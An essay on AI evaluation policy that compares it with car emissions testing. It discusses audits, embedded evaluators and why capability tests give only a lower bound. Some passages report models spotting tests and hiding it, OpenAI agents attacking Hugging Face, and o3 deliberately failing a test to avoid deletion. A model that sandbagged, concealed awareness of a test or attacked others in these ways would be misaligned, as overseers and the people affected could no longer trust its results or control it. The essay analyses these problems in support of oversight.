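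A model can still recognize a test when the questions are new. O'Brien cites results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on the model's own remarks would therefore miss most cases.

An RDE trip is a real journey, so the measuring equipment is the only artificial thing the car could detect. The equivalent for AI would be a test built from customers' actual work, with the same files and tools. Another remedy, which O'Brien recommends, is to give outside evaluators access to the model's internal workings. They could then try to suppress its awareness of the test and observe what it does. Most evaluators do not yet have this access.

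### Testers the developer does not choose

Carmakers chose and paid the technical services that tested their cars. Illinois has gone further than any other US state in requiring outside checks on AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual independent audits from a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits apply to developers above the training-compute and revenue thresholds that California uses for its heaviest duties. Advocates sought the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports. The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind.

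The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audits as a significant change from companies reporting on their own compliance, but the developer still hires the auditor. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the auditor must assess whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. These duties concern procedures, so an auditor could confirm, without measuring the model again, that a company follows a weak framework perfectly.

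The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that. The EU's penalties for missing a CO2 target could cost a large carmaker far more.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model is not enough. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face began much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. Unlike a car, which cannot pollute the streets before it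 leaves the factory, an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

The agreements differ considerably. The table draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's account of Apollo's terms.

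| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
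| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can request them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

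Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessments are very narrow in scope and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz considers the four organisations OpenAI chose credible, but concludes that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

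Staffing is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people can still investigate one question thoroughly, so the choice of question matters a great deal, and it is safer for the evaluator to choose it.

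#### Who pays

Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two were already business partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

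Donations avoid that conflict of interest, but they provide less money and may not continue. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which has to cover all of its research. If a regulator collected a levy from large developers and passed it on to evaluators, they could have steady funding and remain independent. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work.

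On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outside testers. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists this among several proposals for US law, including one that would let the authorities block a model whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. Test results would then have far greater consequences, so developers near a threshold would have more reason to tune their models to the tests. Licensing testers would not prevent this if developers could still choose the most lenient one, much as carmakers could choose where to apply for approval.

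In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The November proposal partly answers this criticism by giving the government a role, but it is not yet law.

### Retesting and monitoring after release

European authorities test cars that customers already own. AI developers come closest to this when they let outsiders repeatedly review their risk assessments. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio is now examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish at its level of access.

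An outside laboratory can rent a car and repeat the official test. An independent retest of an AI model would need a version without the safeguards used in the public release and a secure place to use it. It would also need a rule about which changes to a model require a new test.

On-board monitors record every journey a car makes. For AI, the equivalent would be records of how people use a model, but the developer holds them and they contain private conversations. Customer data are among the few things Anthropic does not show METR. O'Brien cites a report by the US standards institute NIST, which finds broad agreement that monitoring after release is necessary, but also that validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage.

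Usage records would also be harder to interpret than fuel readings. If reviewers check n randomly chosen conversations and find no serious misuse, the true rate p could still be as high as the value at which such a clean result has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Even if a million conversations contain no serious misuse, the true rate could still be about 3 per million. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a month would have about 3,000 cases, and one might be enough to cause a disaster. Fuel use is different because regulators care about the average, which a large sample estimates well.

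Illinois will also require developers to report significant safety incidents, and its law creates confidential channels for employees who raise concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Incident reports are useful but come after something has gone wrong. Employees may be able to warn earlier, particularly if their company put little effort into a test.

### Scheduled recalibration

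The EU set dates for correcting the utility factor of plug-in hybrids, then proposed to defer the second correction just before it was due. AI evaluators have no fixed schedule for updating their tests. METR replaces tasks when they become too easy for models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

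When a test changes, someone has to run the same AI models on the old and new versions, as the EU did with cars under the NEDC and the WLTP. Otherwise a change in the test can look like a change in the models. The EU's experience also suggests basing the conversion between old and new scores on measured results instead of declared ones.

OpenAI has suggested a different kind of measure, the perplexity of its base models, as Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports. A base model is the result of the first, large stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does this:

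perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens (pieces of text), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity has the advantage of not depending on how skilfully a tester asks questions, but it does not show which dangerous tasks a model can do. It also does not measure what a model gains in later training, so if a rule limited progress in perplexity, developers could shift more effort to those later stages. To compare companies, testers would need to use the same text and adjust for differences in how models divide it into tokens.

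### Where the comparison fails

Drivers can check a car's CO2 emissions against their fuel receipts, which also set an upper limit because a car cannot emit more carbon than was in the fuel it burned. No comparable record sets an upper limit on what an AI model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can only establish a lower bound on ability. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail because the testers have not found the right way to ask. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software fault, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A rule with a 50% threshold would have classified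 the model as safe based on the first result.

The example may reflect a poor first test as much as a limit of testing in general. If several well-funded teams try hard and the score stops rising, a low result becomes better evidence of low ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar point about human misuse. Testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers can, and access to a version without safety training gives testers an advantage. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model, and a government might have more resources than the testers.

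Barnett and Thiergart's argument is harder to answer for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester has found. O'Brien describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 found a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed. Such a model may deceive its developer as well as the regulator, so the developer, unlike Volkswagen, has its own reasons to want the truth.

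AI tests also become outdated much faster than car tests. The NEDC remained in use for decades. On METR's original measure, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every four months. If the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours and the best model can complete 2-hour tasks, models would reach the test's limit after three doublings, or about one year. The EU agreed the correction for plug-in hybrids in July 2022 and first applied it 30 months later. At METR's rate, task length would grow about 180-fold over those 30 months.

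A car is largely finished when it receives type approval. AI developers release new versions within months, and customers connect the models to new tools. As the GPT-4 Turbo example shows, better tools can change what a model can do even if the model stays the same. A single approval before release would therefore be less useful for an AI model than for a car.

### Decay and repair

One common conclusion from records like that of car testing is that any measure used for regulation will become less reliable. The argument is that a rule makes a good result valuable. If improving the result costs less than improving the product, firms will improve the result first, and competitors that refuse will lose money. The best evidence for this is the growth of the CO2 gap under the NEDC, and the inflated WLTP values also support it.

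The record on nitrogen oxides contradicts the claim that any measure decays once firms optimize for it. Roadside measurements show that new diesel cars became much cleaner when the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test made cleaning the exhaust the easiest way to pass. A prediction that the test will eventually decay can't be proved wrong unless it gives a date, though those who expect decay can point out that RDE is still young and that harder driving raises emissions.

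The cost of tuning is therefore central, and the incentives are worse in AI than they were for cars. A carmaker had to spend money to prepare a test car, whereas an AI developer saves money by testing less thoroughly.

The other conclusion is that paying for independent checks can make a flawed measure reliable again. This assumes that outsiders can obtain data the firm does not control and publish what they find, and that a regulator then acts. The California road tests that led to the exposure of Volkswagen's software support this conclusion well.

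Regulators have not always acted on good data, however. Drivers' records showed a growing CO2 gap years before the EU replaced the NEDC, and the European Commission has proposed freezing the factor for plug-in hybrids despite readings from millions of cars.

The assumption about outside data is also weaker for AI. In November 2026 METR published an analysis of internal data from Anthropic, which found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could not have found this out on their own. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details could help others speed up too. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in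 2027*, notes that the redactions include some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR, whereas any research group could repeat the Californian road tests.

Decay and repair can both happen to the same measure. Suppose a gap grows by g percentage points a year, and every T years a correction removes a share r of it. The gap just before each correction then settles at

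gap = g × T ÷ r

Under the NEDC, the gap grew by about 2 percentage points a year. In the German data, the switch to the WLTP removed about three quarters of it, although inflated declarations made the reduction look larger than it was. At these rates, the gap would reach 40 points with a correction every 15 years and about 13 points with one every 5 years. This assumes that carmakers tune their cars to the test at the same speed after each correction.

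Nobody has measured g for AI capability tests, because there is no equivalent of fuel receipts to compare the results with. Models outgrow the tests so quickly that corrections would probably be needed every few months. That would require permanent staff and funding, but most current agreements with outside evaluators are short pilots that developers can decline to renew.
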